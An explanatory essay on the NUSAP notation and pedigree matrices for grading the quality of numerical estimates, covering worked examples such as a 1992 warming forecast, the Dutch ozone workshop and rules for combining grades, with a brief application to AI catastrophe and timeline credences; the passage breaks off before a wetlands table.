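# NUSAP and pedigree matrices: grading the quality of AI risk estimates

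## What NUSAP adds to a number

NUSAP is a notation for qualifying the numbers that people use in making policy. The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first two entries give the quantity, and the other three describe how inexact it is, how far to rely on it and how somebody arrived at it. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz published the scheme in 1986. In *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1990) blamed the neglect of uncertainty and quality partly on a prejudice that mathematical language is inherently precise. Their examples came mostly from environmental and technological risk, where decisions cannot wait for good data.

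Whoever makes a measurement usually has a fair idea of how good it is, but that judgment is not passed on with the number. Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted to fix this common problem. *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research* (1992), which they wrote with the ecological economist Robert Costanza, describes how it plays out. Researchers talking among themselves know which methods are shaky, but once a figure reaches other scientists or a ministry, people presume that it is good. If it later turns out to be bad, they lose faith in comparable figures too, because participants in policy debates tend to give all experts equal credit, and discrediting one damages the credibility of the others.

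Suppose a scientific adviser has an estimate that the chance of a serious accident is one in a million, and she knows a dozen reasons to distrust it. Lay readers will give up if she lists them all, but if she omits them or reduces them to a simple statistic, her critics can accuse her of claiming a certainty she doesn't have. Slow hazards make this harder, because a warning looks alarmist when nothing happens for a few years, and a reassurance looks negligent if harm follows. Declining to give a figure looks like a failure to do her job. Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted her to be able to give the number along with a short code for its quality.

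Costanza and his co-authors argue that error bars are not enough, because statisticians generally start from a probability distribution without asking how well anyone knows it. This does little harm when there are plenty of controlled readings, but with only a few scattered ones, a significance test may depend more on assumptions about the shape of the data than on the data. They quote the statistician John Bailar, who had written that in problems such as the health risks of chemicals, random variability is small compared with the other uncertainties. They offer NUSAP as a deliberately coarse complement to the standard techniques.

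### Inexactness, unreliability and ignorance

The notation is based on a distinction between three kinds of uncertainty. Inexactness is the scatter among repeated readings, which an error bar shows. Unreliability concerns how much confidence the figure as a whole deserves, since an instrument or method may bias every reading in the same direction. Ignorance covers gaps in knowledge that fall outside both, such as an anomaly that researchers have discounted or a theory that nobody has thought of yet.

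The accepted constants of physics show why an error bar alone is not enough. Funtowicz and Ravetz (1994) point out in *The worth of a songbird* that the accepted values have jumped around over the years, often by more than the error bar on the previous estimate. The physicists' error bars described the scatter of their readings but missed some other source of error.

Nobody can state what they don't know, but describing the state of the art in a field, such as whether it has a theory and whether its data come from experiments, can show roughly where knowledge stops. Funtowicz and Ravetz make this argument in *Indicators*, an undated paper whose latest reference is from 1987, in answer to their own question of how anyone could record ignorance. *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1993) gives each kind of uncertainty its own place in the notation: spread for inexactness,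 assessment for unreliability, and pedigree for the border with ignorance.

### The marksman

Costanza and his co-authors use a marksman to explain the difference between precision and accuracy. He is precise if his shots cluster tightly, and accurate if the cluster is near the bullseye. With a defective sight, he can be precise but inaccurate, putting every bullet through the same wrong hole. Conversely, the best available scientific data may be quite imprecise and still reliably represent the thing measured.

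A shooter can walk up to the target and see where the shots landed, but researchers usually can't check an estimate against the true value. They can compute precision from the variance of their readings, but they know accuracy only indirectly, from accumulated experience of how the system behaves. NUSAP therefore replaces accuracy with a grade, which is a judgment of the process that produced the number. A poor process can hit the right value by luck, and a careful one can miss it, so a grade is at most evidence about accuracy.

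Spread and grade can therefore vary separately. The 1992 paper re-expresses an earlier valuation of Louisiana wetlands, including their contribution to several fisheries. The figure for menhaden has a spread of ±20% and a grade of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The figure for blue crab has a wider spread, ±40%, but a better grade, 0.6. A reader who saw only the error bars would trust the menhaden figure more.

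The 1994 paper adds a third way for the marksman to fail: there may be no target, in which case neither a tighter cluster nor a better sight would help. Similarly, a mathematical model can leave out what matters even when its data are fine and its parameters well chosen.

Later users of the scheme kept this separation. In *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, Van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues treat spread and "strength" (their word for the grade) as independent properties of a number. They argue that a wide spread reflects real variability in the system when strength is high, but may come from imperfect knowledge when strength is low, in which case more research might change it. The error bar looks the same in both cases, though they call for different responses.

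### The five entries

The numeral is usually an ordinary number, but it can be an expression such as "a million". Guidance on NUSAP from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, distinguishes this from the number between 999,999 and 1,000,001. Costanza and his co-authors show the difference by adding 5 to 1,000,000. School arithmetic gives 1,000,005, which makes sense only if somebody has counted the million exactly. If the million is an estimate, adding five leaves it at a million. The zeros are ambiguous because each may be a digit that somebody has established or a filler that shows only how large the number is. In NUSAP the sum is written 1E6 + 5E0 = 1E6, where E6 means "times ten to the sixth power", so the reader can see that the two quantities are of different orders of magnitude. Funtowicz and Ravetz illustrate the error with a museum attendant who told visitors that some dinosaur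 bones were 56,000,012 years old, because they had been 56,000,000 years old when he started work there twelve years earlier.

The unit may be a plain one, such as grams, or may include further information, such as the date at which it is evaluated (Funtowicz, 2021). People add a date most often when the unit is money, because a 1983 dollar and a 2021 dollar buy different amounts. The scale of the unit also matters. A kilowatt is a millionth of a gigawatt, but Costanza and his co-authors treat the two as different indices because people who work in kilowatts measure and account for things at a very different level from people who work in gigawatts. For the wetlands they suggest thousands of dollars per acre per year, so that readers don't expect an estimate precise to the cent.

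Spread is how inexact the number is, expressed as a ±, a percentage or "a factor of". PBL's guidance suggests estimating it by statistical analysis of data, by varying a model's inputs to see how much the result moves, or by running the model many times on randomly drawn inputs, possibly with the help of expert elicitation, a structured way to obtain experts' judgments. The spread is itself inexact, so fine gradations are pointless, and the 1992 paper mostly uses steps of 10%. Large percentages need care because a spread of ±50% already means that the top of the range is three times the bottom, and ±67% means five times. When the spread is as large as the number itself, the paper switches to "a factor of". The number must not have more digits than its spread justifies, so 10.85 with a spread of ±10% has two digits too many.

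Assessment is the first qualitative entry in the notation. It holds a judgment of how reliable the number is, such as the significance level of a statistical test, the word "optimistic" or "pessimistic" beside a forecast, or a safety engineer's remark that an estimate is conservative by some factor. Some experimental scientists already write two ± terms after a result, one for random error and one for systematic error, and the systematic error corresponds to assessment. PBL warns that people can estimate a systematic error well only in retrospect, and that it can then surprise them. This warning applies well beyond the laboratory. The 1992 paper puts the grade in this entry.

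Pedigree is an evaluation of how people produced the number and, where relevant, how others will use it. The evaluator scores it with a pedigree matrix, a table whose columns are criteria and whose rows describe in words what each score means, usually from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong). Different sorts of information need different matrices. The grade is the sum of the scores divided by the maximum possible total. Costanza and his co-authors ask readers to treat it as a suggestive index, not a measured quantity. It is not a probability, so a grade of 0.5 does not mean that the number has an even chance of being right.

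The five entries always come in the same order, so a reader can tell them apart by position without labels, as with tens and units in an ordinary number. The 1992 paper suggests that the numeral and the grade are enough for many policy makers.

### A warming forecast, graded in 1992

The World Resources Institute, a research organisation in Washington, had forecast that the average temperature of the earth would rise by between 1.6 and 4.5 degrees Celsius over the following 40 years. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, criticised the forecast in 1987, and Costanza and his co-authors took it as their example. With the pedigree in braces, which their notation allows, it becomes:

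3 °C, ±50%, [0.5], {2,2,2}

The first three entries need only arithmetic. The middle of the range is 3.05 and its half-width is 1.45, or about 48% of the middle. The authors round this to 3 ± 50%, or 1.5 to 4.5, which they say is more faithful to the scientific meaning than the original. That seems right, because nobody making such a forecast could tell a lower bound of 1.6 degrees from one of 1.5.

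The pedigree has three scores, for theory, data and social acceptance. A theoretical model of the effect of carbon dioxide on temperature would score 3 for theory. Because Maddox had written of severe uncertainties on time scales of both millions of years and days, the authors allow only a computational model, which approximates the causal mechanisms, and score it 2. For data, educated guesses would score 1, and historical or field records from instruments would score 3. The model's data were better than guesses, but few came from instruments, so the authors call them calculated data, resting indirectly on measurement, and score them 2. They judge acceptance among scientists to be medium, also a 2, because Maddox's complaints concerned the policy implications and not the quantity itself. The scores add up to 6 out of a possible 12, which gives 0.5.

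Funtowicz and Ravetz had also graded the same forecast in *Indicators*, as 3 : °C,2030 : ±50% : Low : (2,2,3,1). The unit includes a date, although no money is involved, because a three-degree rise means little unless one knows when it is expected. The matrix has four columns, since it scores acceptance of the result separately from the state of the field. The field gets a 1, "embryonic", because it lacks realistic, theory-based models around which rival schools could form. The result gets a 3, high acceptance, because Maddox's criticisms were about policy and not the quantity. The 1992 grading uses the same reason to justify a 2.

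The total happens to be half the maximum both times, 8 out of 16 and 6 out of 12. Still, if the method's inventors can give identical evidence scores a point apart, readers should not make much of small differences between grades. On a matrix of three criteria, a single point shifts the grade by about 0.08.

The assessment entry differs more seriously. In *Indicators* it is "Low", and Funtowicz and Ravetz explain that they are judging how useful the forecast is for decisions, given how little anyone knew about the policy options. In 1992 the entry is a grade based on how the number was produced. A forecast can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so anyone who writes a NUSAP expression should say which they mean.

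Both papers conclude that knowledge of the problem was too weak and unfocused for effective decisions. That is a lot to conclude from three middling scores. A grade describes the knowledge behind a number, but whether to act also depends on what is at stake, which NUSAP does not record. The pedigree cannot settle whether a rise of 1.5 degrees, the bottom of the range, would be enough to justify action. The scores also date from 1992 and rely on a 1987 commentary, so they are no guide to the quality of later warming forecasts.

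### Measured frequencies and stated credences

Two kinds of figure in the AI debate raise the same difficulty as the warming forecast. A catastrophe probability is a stated probability that AI causes some disaster, which may be human extinction, the lasting disempowerment of humanity, or the death of a large part of it. A timeline figure is a stated date, or a probability by a date, for AI reaching some defined level of capability. The unit entry matters for both, because "10%" is incomplete without an event and a deadline, just as the warming forecast was incomplete without 2030. Both usually record a credence, which is a person's degree of confidence in a claim.

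A frequency comes from counting. If an engineer tests 10,000 valves and 20 fail, the failure rate is 0.2%, the count implies a sampling error of roughly ±20% of that rate, and a doubter can test another batch. Nobody can do this for human extinction or the first arrival of a technology. Someone who puts the chance of such an event at 10% is reporting how confident she is after weighing arguments, analogies and perhaps a model. Another person may look at the same material and say 1%, and neither has made a counting error. A survey can show how far respondents disagree, but that disagreement is not sampling error, and close agreement may only mean that they have relied on the same sources.

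Credences still have some value. In the 1990 book, Funtowicz and Ravetz consider a forecast of the future price of a commodity that a cartel is holding artificially high. The forecasters have no experiments to draw on, but they do have a long history of expertise in the field and a well-tried model for putting experts' guesses into mathematical form, so they have some basis for the forecast. A pedigree is meant to record, among other things, how much of that background exists for a given AI figure.

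The 1992 paper takes a similar view of subjective probabilities, the formal name for credences that obey the rules of probability. It describes them as a way for analysts to make up for missing statistics and causal theory. They are good at describing spread in detail, since an expert can give a whole distribution instead of one number and a margin. But the distribution is itself uncertain, and probability theory can express that only with a further distribution over the first, which the paper describes as hard to interpret. The paper uses the grade to express this uncertainty instead. A 10% from counted valves and a 10% from a worried expert then have the same numeral but very different pedigrees.

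## How a pedigree matrix is built and scored

Each kind of information needs its own pedigree matrix because each can be unreliable for different reasons. An emission total may be poor because nobody measured the emissions directly. A research result may rest on good measurements, yet other researchers in the field may not accept it. Researchers have therefore drawn up separate matrices for research results, emission records, environmental models and the assumptions in a calculation.

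To build a pedigree matrix, analysts pick the features of the production process that matter most for the kind of number being graded, and write a short phrase describing each score on each feature. The phrases are meant to make scoring less arbitrary, since a scorer can look for the description that fits instead of deciding from scratch whether data deserve a 2 or a 3. Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen (2005), in *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments*, warn that no single phrase can capture everything an expert may consider, and they advise people to apply a matrix with some flexibility and creativity. This flexibility makes a matrix easier to use, but it also allows two careful people to read the same phrase differently.

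### Theory, data and acceptance

The matrix that Costanza and colleagues published in 1992, the source of the {2,2,2} for the warming forecast, has three columns.

The warming forecast used only the middle scores of the theory and data columns. Its computational model scores 2 for theory, and it lacked the theoretical model needed for a 3. An established theory, with many validation tests and well-understood causal mechanisms, scores 4. Statistical processing, which finds correlations without any mechanism, scores 1, and a bare definition or assertion scores 0. In the data column, controlled experiments and statistically valid samples score 4, field records 3, calculated data 2, educated guesses 1, and pure guesses 0.

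Acceptance is a social criterion. A score of 4 means that everyone except cranks accepts the result, and 3 means everyone except rebels. A field with competing schools gets a 2, an embryonic field gets a 1, and no acceptance gets a 0. Costanza and colleagues include this column because a measurement with good theory and good data can still be very uncertain if it has not yet survived peer review and won scientific consensus. It is the easiest of the three columns to object to, since a whole field can be wrong together. It makes more sense as evidence about process, because a result that many competent people have tried to refute has been tested more thoroughly than one that nobody has examined.

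A pedigree score depends on the matrix used, so anyone who publishes a pedigree has to say which matrix that is. For example, calculated data get a score of 2 in the 1992 matrix but only 1 in a research matrix that Kloprogge and colleagues reprint and credit to Funtowicz and Ravetz's 1990 book.

### The five criteria

A different matrix became standard for estimates used in calculations. Four of its criteria (proxy, empirical basis, method and validation) come from a matrix for monitoring emissions, printed in PBL's guidance. Van der Sluijs and colleagues added theoretical understanding as a criterion when they assessed TIMER, a model of the world's energy system, because theory about how energy systems develop was still at an early stage.

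| Score | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation | Theoretical understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure of the thing wanted | Controlled experiments; large sample of direct measurements | Best available practice in a well-established discipline | Compared with independent measurements of the same variable over a long period | Well-established theory |
| 3 | Good fit | Historical or field data; uncontrolled experiments; small sample of direct measurements | Reliable method, common in an established discipline; or best practice in an immature one | Compared with independent measurements of a closely related variable over a shorter period | Accepted theory, but partial |
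| 2 | Well correlated, but not the same thing | Modelled or derived data; indirect measurements | Acceptable method, limited consensus on its reliability | Comparison measurements not independent, or of a proxy, or over a limited range | Partial theory, limited consensus on its reliability |
| 1 | Weak correlation | Educated guesses; rules of thumb | Preliminary method, reliability unknown | Weak and very indirect | Preliminary theory |
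| 0 | Not clearly related | Crude speculation | No discernible rigour | None | Crude speculation |

Van der Sluijs and colleagues applied the first four criteria to an estimate of yearly emissions of volatile organic compounds (solvents that evaporate) from paint in the Netherlands. Nobody measures these emissions directly, so analysts calculate them from sales figures for five sectors, compiled by an umbrella organisation of paint producers, and from the national statistics office's figure for imported paint. They have to assume how much solvent the imported paint contains and how the imports divide among the sectors, and they rely on experts' guesses about how much thinner people add. The scores for these inputs show how the criteria differ in practice.

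Proxy is how closely the quantity measured or modelled matches the quantity the user wants. It covers mismatched definitions, unrepresentative samples, gaps in coverage and oversimplification. The figure for imported paint scored 3, but the assumed solvent content of that paint scored only 1.

Empirical basis measures how far a number rests on direct observation. Import volumes scored 4 and the sales figures 3.5. Thinner use scored 1 in every sector, the level the matrix assigns to educated guesses.

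The method score reflects the standards that peers in the relevant discipline apply to collecting, checking and revising data, so it is partly relative to the discipline. The best available practice in a young field can score 3, the same as a routine reliable method in an established one. A high method score therefore does not imply that the method would impress people outside the field.

Validation measures whether anyone has checked the number, and the assumptions behind it, against an independent source. Often no such source covers the same quantity over the same years, so the checker has to use a related quantity, a shorter period of overlap or data at a different scale, each of which lowers the score.

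Theoretical understanding is how well anyone can explain why the quantity takes the value it does and how it will change. A number can score well on the other four criteria and badly on this one. For example, a shopkeeper with excellent till records may have no idea why umbrella sales doubled in a dry month. This makes her forecast for next year less reliable, though her record of last year is unaffected.

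Van der Sluijs and colleagues note that the columns are independent, so a scorer should judge each one separately and not assume that a number in the third row for data also belongs in the third row for method. In the paint study, the sales figures for some sectors scored 3 for proxy, 3.5 for empirical basis, 4 for method and 0 for validation. The producers had good data and sound methods, but nobody had compared the result with anything else. These figures still got a grade of 0.7 out of 1, compared with 0.3 for the assumed solvent content of imported paint. Someone who sees only the 0.7 will miss the zero for validation, which is more important for many uses.

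The criteria can still overlap. The table mentions proxies under validation as well as in the proxy column, so a scorer might mark down an indirect measure twice. Giving every criterion the same weight in the grade is also a choice, and it is not obvious that a failure of validation should lower the grade only as much as a slightly loose proxy. There is a separate dispute over whether such scores should be added up at all.

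### Getting scores from experts

The scores come from people, preferably several, who know the number well. Scoring is therefore a form of expert elicitation, and the Dutch researchers developed two versions of it.

The scores for the paint emissions came from interviews with experts. The interviewer first explained the task and the common errors in expert judgment, including overconfidence, which makes people give ranges that are too narrow, anchoring, which keeps them close to the first figure they think of, and motivational bias, where they have a reason to want a particular answer. The expert then talked freely about the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence for each input. Next, they went through the criteria one at a time, with a score for each. The interviewer asked for a probability distribution only after the scoring.

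The order seems sensible, because an expert who has just admitted that nobody ever checked a figure will find it harder to put a tight range around it. The interviews also uncovered things that no score would have shown. Van der Sluijs and colleagues list five disputable assumptions in the calculation, 15 sources of error, and four places where somebody might have had a motive to distort the data. Some published scores are halves, such as 3.5 or 1.5, and the matrix has no phrase for these.

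Interviews become laborious when a model has dozens of doubtful inputs. For the energy model, the researchers instead held a workshop with 19 experts in three parallel groups. Each participant received cards that defined the inputs and had space for scores. A moderator introduced one card at a time, and participants debated how well founded the input was before each filled in the card alone.

Participants discuss the evidence before scoring it so that they can fill gaps in each other's knowledge. One person may know that a survey had a poor response rate, and another that a second data set agrees with it. The scores improve when everybody has heard both. The organisers did not ask the group to reach a consensus, because they regard disagreement among experts as part of the uncertainty.

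This procedure makes the scores less independent because participants argue for twenty minutes before scoring. Similar scores may reflect shared evidence or only the influence of one persuasive participant. Having participants score alone both before and after the discussion would show which, but would make the day longer. The workshop procedure collects only the later scores, so a narrow spread among them is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears.

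### Radar and kite diagrams

Six experts scoring one input on five criteria produce 30 scores, which are hard to read in a table. PBL's guidance describes two ways of plotting them, and an invented example shows how they work.

Suppose a city council wants to know how many bicycle thefts happen there in a year. An analyst multiplies the number of thefts in police records by a factor to allow for unreported thefts. Anna, Bram and Carla discuss the estimate and then score it. They disagree most about method. Anna and Bram think the factor came from a standard kind of survey, but Carla has read the survey and thinks it was worthless.

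| Criterion | Anna | Bram | Carla | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.7 | 2 | 3 |
| Empirical basis | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 2 | 3 |
| Method | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Validation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Theoretical understanding | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.7 | 1 | 2 |

Both diagrams start from a pentagon with one corner for each criterion, where the centre stands for 0 and the corners for 4. (Four criteria would give a square, which looks more like a kite.) In a radar diagram, a coloured line joins each scorer's five scores, and a black line joins the averages. Anna's and Bram's lines would nearly coincide, while Carla's would drop to the centre on the method axis. The diagram shows each person's scores, but it becomes hard to read with many scorers.

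A kite diagram shows the scores in traffic-light colours. The green area extends to the lowest score on each criterion, here 2, 2, 0, 1 and 1, and shows the strength that even the most critical scorer grants. The amber area extends from there to the highest scores, 3, 3, 3, 1 and 2, and shows the range of disagreement. Everything beyond that is red, the strength that no scorer claims. For the bicycles, the validation corner has no amber because all three scorers gave it a 1, and the method corner has no green because Carla gave it a 0.

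One low score can therefore remove the green at a corner. PBL adds a light green area to show how far the green would reach without the outlier. Leaving out Carla's 0 would move the method corner from 0 to 3. PBL identifies outliers separately on each criterion, so a light green kite can leave out one person's score for method and another's for proxy, and it may not match the opinion of any actual group of people.

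A kite diagram preserves information that an average loses. In the example, the average score for method is 2, which means an acceptable method with limited consensus on its reliability. None of the three scorers chose that description. Two think the method is reliable and one, Carla, thinks it has no rigour. The useful next step is to read the survey, because if Carla is right, the factor and the total are both worthless. PBL notes that averaging experts' opinions is controversial in elicitation generally, and lists avoiding it as an advantage of the kite.

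One weakness of kites is that the green area can shrink but not grow as more people score, because a new scorer can lower a minimum or raise a maximum but can't do the reverse. A kite from six experts will therefore tend to show less green and more amber than a kite from three, even if the knowledge behind the two numbers is equally good. PBL sensibly calls the green area an *apparent* minimal consensus.

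### A matrix for assumptions

The five criteria suit inputs that someone could in principle measure. But the result of a long calculation also depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions, such as that a trend will continue, that one scenario is representative, or that some effect is too small to include. These assumptions don't appear in the list of inputs with an error bar.

Kloprogge and colleagues wanted a matrix for rating assumptions. They consider every assumption partly subjective, because two analysts with the same problem will probably not make exactly the same ones. Politics may influence the choice, but so may the discipline the analyst trained in, a preference for one type of model, or a deadline. Nobody can work out how much each of these mattered, because the analyst is unaware of some of them. The matrix therefore rates how much room an assumption leaves for such influences,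 whether or not they played a part. The scale stops at 2 because the researchers could not think of any useful further levels.

| Criterion | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational limitations (time, money, data, software) | Hardly influenced the choice | Moderately influenced it | Without them, a totally different assumption |
| Plausibility | Plausible | Acceptable | Fictive or speculative |
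| Choice space | Hardly any alternatives | Limited choice of alternatives | Ample choice of alternatives |
| Agreement among peers | Many would have assumed the same | Several would | Few would |
| Agreement among stakeholders | Many would have assumed the same | Several would | Few would |
| Sensitivity to the analyst's views and interests | Hardly sensitive | Moderately sensitive | Sensitive |
| Influence on results | Local only | Greatly determines the result of its step | Greatly determines the final result |

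An assumption with many alternatives gets a lower score for choice space, because the choice depended more on the analyst's preferences. On the agreement criteria, an assumption scores 2 if most peers would have made it, even when a minority strongly disputes it. A 0 does not prove that there is a controversy, because the peers may all agree on a different assumption.

For the seventh criterion, influence on results, analysts would ideally rerun the calculation with each assumption changed, but that can mean building a new model, so the experts estimate the influence instead. Kloprogge and colleagues average the other six scores and keep the seventh separate. They look for weak links, which are assumptions that score low on both the average and the seventh criterion. These are choices that left a lot of room for subjective influence and also largely determine the result.

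### The ozone workshop

They tried the matrix on two results that the Dutch environmental agency had published in its national outlook of 2000. One was the number of deaths and emergency hospital admissions due to ozone in the air. The calculation had several linked steps, including a computer model of smog over Europe.

The researchers reconstructed the calculation from documents and from interviews with the people who had carried it out, then listed its assumptions. Some were explicit in the documents, and others they had to deduce. Experts at a workshop corrected the list and added to it, bringing it to 24 assumptions.

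The organisers of the ozone group had planned for eight people, but three cancelled shortly beforehand, leaving five, including the facilitator and a note taker. Under the planned procedure, each participant picked the seven assumptions that seemed most important and ranked them. The top choice earned seven points, the next six, and so on, and the totals gave the group ranking. The participants then took the cards in that order, discussed each criterion briefly, and scored it individually. The group did not finish in the four hours, so the organisers asked participants to fill in the remaining cards later and send them in. Those cards presumably received less discussion than the others, or none.

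Van der Sluijs and colleagues report that the participants chose 14 of the 24 assumptions as key and that two of these proved the weakest. One was that the global background concentration of ozone would stay constant over the outlook's 30 years. The other was that the uncertainty in estimating health effects from ozone concentrations came only from the relative risk, which compares how likely people exposed to ozone are to fall ill with how likely unexposed people are.

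The latter is an assumption about uncertainty itself. If it is wrong, a range computed from the relative risk alone leaves out part of the uncertainty and will usually be too narrow, with no sign that anything is missing. An ordinary error analysis would not have caught this, because it takes its own sources of error as given. People found the problem by using the matrix, which required them to ask who else would have made the same choice.

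The full report on the method gives a different count. In their summary, Kloprogge and colleagues say that the experts arrived at four key ozone assumptions, and they list four weak links. These are the two above, the assumption that today's worst weather conditions for ozone will also be the worst in future, and the assumption that emission factors and growth in volume develop in a harmonised way across Europe. The two accounts agree on the 24 assumptions, and the difference may come only from using different cutoffs on the same ranking. They still give different answers for how many assumptions deserve attention.

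The procedure can easily change, as it did in the other case, a forecast of how climate change would alter the length of the growing season. That group had eight people, again counting the facilitator and note taker. Most of them found that they knew too little about the climate model's assumptions to rank them alone, so the group dropped the individual ranking and rated each assumption's importance in open discussion. They picked seven key assumptions out of 23. One of the weak links was the assumption that the length of the growing season was relevant to report at all, a kind of problem that this matrix can catch but the five criteria cannot.

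Everyone at the workshop was there for their expertise on some part of the calculation. When they scored agreement among stakeholders, they were guessing what farmers, patients or companies would have assumed, with none of those people present to correct them. Kloprogge and colleagues intend the method for stakeholders as well as analysts, but they leave open how to involve them. Until stakeholders take part, these scores will mainly reflect scientists' guesses about their views.

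### Why scorers disagree

Two people may score the same number differently because one of them knows something the other doesn't. The group discussion should remove this kind of disagreement. Once all three had looked at the survey, either Carla would persuade Anna and Bram that her 0 was right, or it would turn out to be a mistake.

Scorers may also agree about the facts but read the matrix differently. "Limited consensus" can mean that a few people object or that hardly anyone is convinced, and data that a field ecologist considers good may seem crude to a career laboratory scientist. Clearer wording and worked examples help. This kind of disagreement is the least interesting but probably common, and a kite diagram shows it in amber, as it does other kinds.

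The remaining disagreement reflects real differences in judgment about how far a type of evidence can be trusted. Two economists may read the same papers, understand the matrix in the same way, and still disagree about whether a thirty-year projection deserves any confidence. Discussion won't settle this, and van der Sluijs and colleagues do not want it to. Averaging the experts' scores would give the user a middling result and hide their disagreement.

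A grade needs a single set of scores, so the Dutch researchers do use the experts' average when they plot grades for many inputs, with an error bar to show how far the experts differed. This seems a fair compromise, because the grade sorts a long list of inputs, and anyone who wants to rely on one of them can go back to the separate scores and the reasons for them.

One test of how much scorers differ comes from life cycle assessment, a field that adds up the environmental burdens of a product from raw material to waste. In the 1990s, seven people used that field's own matrix to score the same ten sets of data about industrial processes. They gave the same score in most cases. Where they differed, the scores were usually adjacent, and fewer than 10% of all scores differed in a way that affected the overall assessment of the data. Scoring a set took less than ten minutes on average. The disagreements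 also revealed which parts of the matrix and its instructions were unclear, which led to better wording.

This is only partly encouraging, because the scorers were judging documented industrial data, for which many of the relevant facts can be looked up. Scoring the theory behind a thirty-year projection, or the plausibility of an assumption, requires much more judgment. No comparable test seems to exist for the five criteria or for the assumptions matrix. The closest evidence comes from Kloprogge and colleagues, who observed after a single workshop with two small groups that their results can be sensitive to the composition of the group and the details of the procedure. Anyone who scores a number alone should therefore expect a colleague's scores to differ by a point on some criteria. On the five-criterion matrix, the grade changes by 0.1 if two scores differ by a point in the same direction.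 A written reason beside each score lets the colleague see whether the difference is about facts, wording or judgment.

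## How grades pass through a calculation, and the diagnostic diagram

Most figures that reach a ministry are the results of calculations, and whoever uses them needs to know how good they are. In their 1992 paper, Costanza and colleagues therefore gave rules for working out the spread and grade of a result from those of its inputs. The rules cover addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Costanza and colleagues called them a first sketch and warned that calculations with many repeated steps might need special rules.

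### Combining spreads

The rules for spread come from the traditional calculus of errors. In sums and differences, the absolute spreads add:

(A ± a) + (B ± b) = (A + B) ± (a + b)

(A ± a) − (B ± b) = (A − B) ± (a + b)

In products and quotients, the percentage spreads add:

(C ± c%) × (D ± d%) = (C × D) ± (c + d)%

(C ± c%) ÷ (D ± d%) = (C ÷ D) ± (c + d)%

If one job takes 40 ± 4 hours and another takes 60 ± 3, the two together take 100 ± 7. The spreads also add in subtraction, because the larger number may be too high while the smaller one is too low. A floor that measures 5 metres ± 2% by 4 metres ± 3% has an area of 20 square metres ± 5%.

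Scientists more often square the spreads, add the squares and take the square root, which would give 100 ± 5 hours for the two jobs. That method assumes the errors are independent, so some of them cancel. Costanza and colleagues left it out to keep the arithmetic simple. Plain addition gives the spread that would result if every error pushed the answer in the same direction, a cautious assumption that is sensible when the inputs share a source.

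The rule for percentages is an approximation, and it becomes less accurate as the spreads grow. If two numbers are both 1 with a spread of ±50%, the rule gives their product a spread of ±100%, or a range of 0 to 2. The actual range is 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) to 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5).

### Combining grades

With grades in square brackets, the two basic rules are:

E, [e] + F, [f] = E + F, [(E × e + F × f) ÷ (E + F)]

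G, [g] × H, [h] = G × H, [the lower of g and h]

The grade of a sum is the average of its items' grades, weighted by the items' size. If an item of 90 has a grade of 0.8 and an item of 10 has a grade of 0.2, the total of 100 has a grade of 0.74, which becomes 0.7 because Costanza and colleagues give grades to one digit. The same formula holds for a difference. A product takes the lowest grade among its factors, so multiplying the same two numbers gives 900 with a grade of 0.2. Costanza and colleagues call this the weak-link principle.

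They justify the average as an intuitive judgment about the quality of a collection, and offer no argument for the weak link beyond the name. A good argument is that a small item in a sum can be badly wrong without changing the total much. But if one number in a product is off by a factor of two, so is the answer, however small that number is and however good the others are.

Under the weak-link rule, the number of weak links doesn't affect the grade. A product of ten factors, each graded 0.5, gets 0.5, the same as one such factor alone. Only the spread grows with the length of the chain. This matters for any argument that multiplies the probabilities of several premises.

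The rules can also give one quantity two grades, depending on the order of the steps. Suppose E and F are the same size, with grades of 0.9 and 0.3, and an analyst has to multiply both by a factor G with a grade of 0.5. If she adds first, E + F gets 0.6, and multiplying by G lowers this to 0.5. If she multiplies first, E × G gets 0.5 and F × G gets 0.3, and adding them gives 0.4. The calculated value is the same either way. Costanza and colleagues expected operations on grades to differ from operations on numbers, but they don't mention this consequence. Anyone who publishes a combined grade should therefore show the order of the steps.

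### When two terms are nearly equal

Both exceptions to the rules for sums and differences apply when the two terms are close together. The first is for subtraction. If one number is 95 ± 1 and another is 92 ± 1, each is uncertain by about 1%, but their difference is 3 ± 2, which is uncertain by 67%. The difference is less reliable than either original number, but the ordinary rule would give it their average grade.

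The correction depends on the ratio of the difference to the average spread of the two terms. The grade does not change if the ratio is above 5 and falls by half if it is below 2. Between 2 and 5, the reduction shrinks linearly from half to zero. In the example, the ratio is 3 ÷ 1 = 3, so the reduction is a third, and two numbers with grades of 0.9 produce a difference with a grade of 0.6. Costanza and colleagues admit that the details are somewhat arbitrary. The problem is common because net figures, such as net migration or net emissions, are often small differences between large totals.

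The other exception raises the grade. If two independent procedures give about the same value, each is evidence for the other, because they are unlikely to contain the same error. The same ratio applies in the opposite direction, so the grade rises by up to 50% as the ratio falls from 5 to 2.

This corroboration rule has some gaps. Two estimates with grades of 0.8 would get 1.2 when they agree, on a scale that ends at 1, and the paper mentions no cap. Two independent estimates that contradict each other keep their average grade, with no penalty. The test also measures agreement in units of spread, so vague estimates pass it more easily than exact ones. If both estimates have a spread of ±200, they can differ by 400 and still get the full bonus.

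### The Louisiana wetlands, step by step

The 1992 paper tests all this on an earlier study of the value of an acre of Louisiana wetland. One method in that study adds up separate estimates of what people would pay for fish, trapping, recreation and storm protection. The total should also include option value, which is what people would pay to keep the chance of using the wetland later, and existence value, which is what they would pay just to know that it is there. The original study had only question marks in the row for these two values, and the 1992 paper replaced them with $500 ± 50%, based on studies of other areas. The other method uses the solar energy the wetland captures as an indicator of its economic value, a link that the paper calls controversial.

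The table shows the published grades beside recalculated ones. For single items, the recalculated grade is the sum of the pedigree scores divided by 12. For combined items, it comes from applying the rules above to the published grades.

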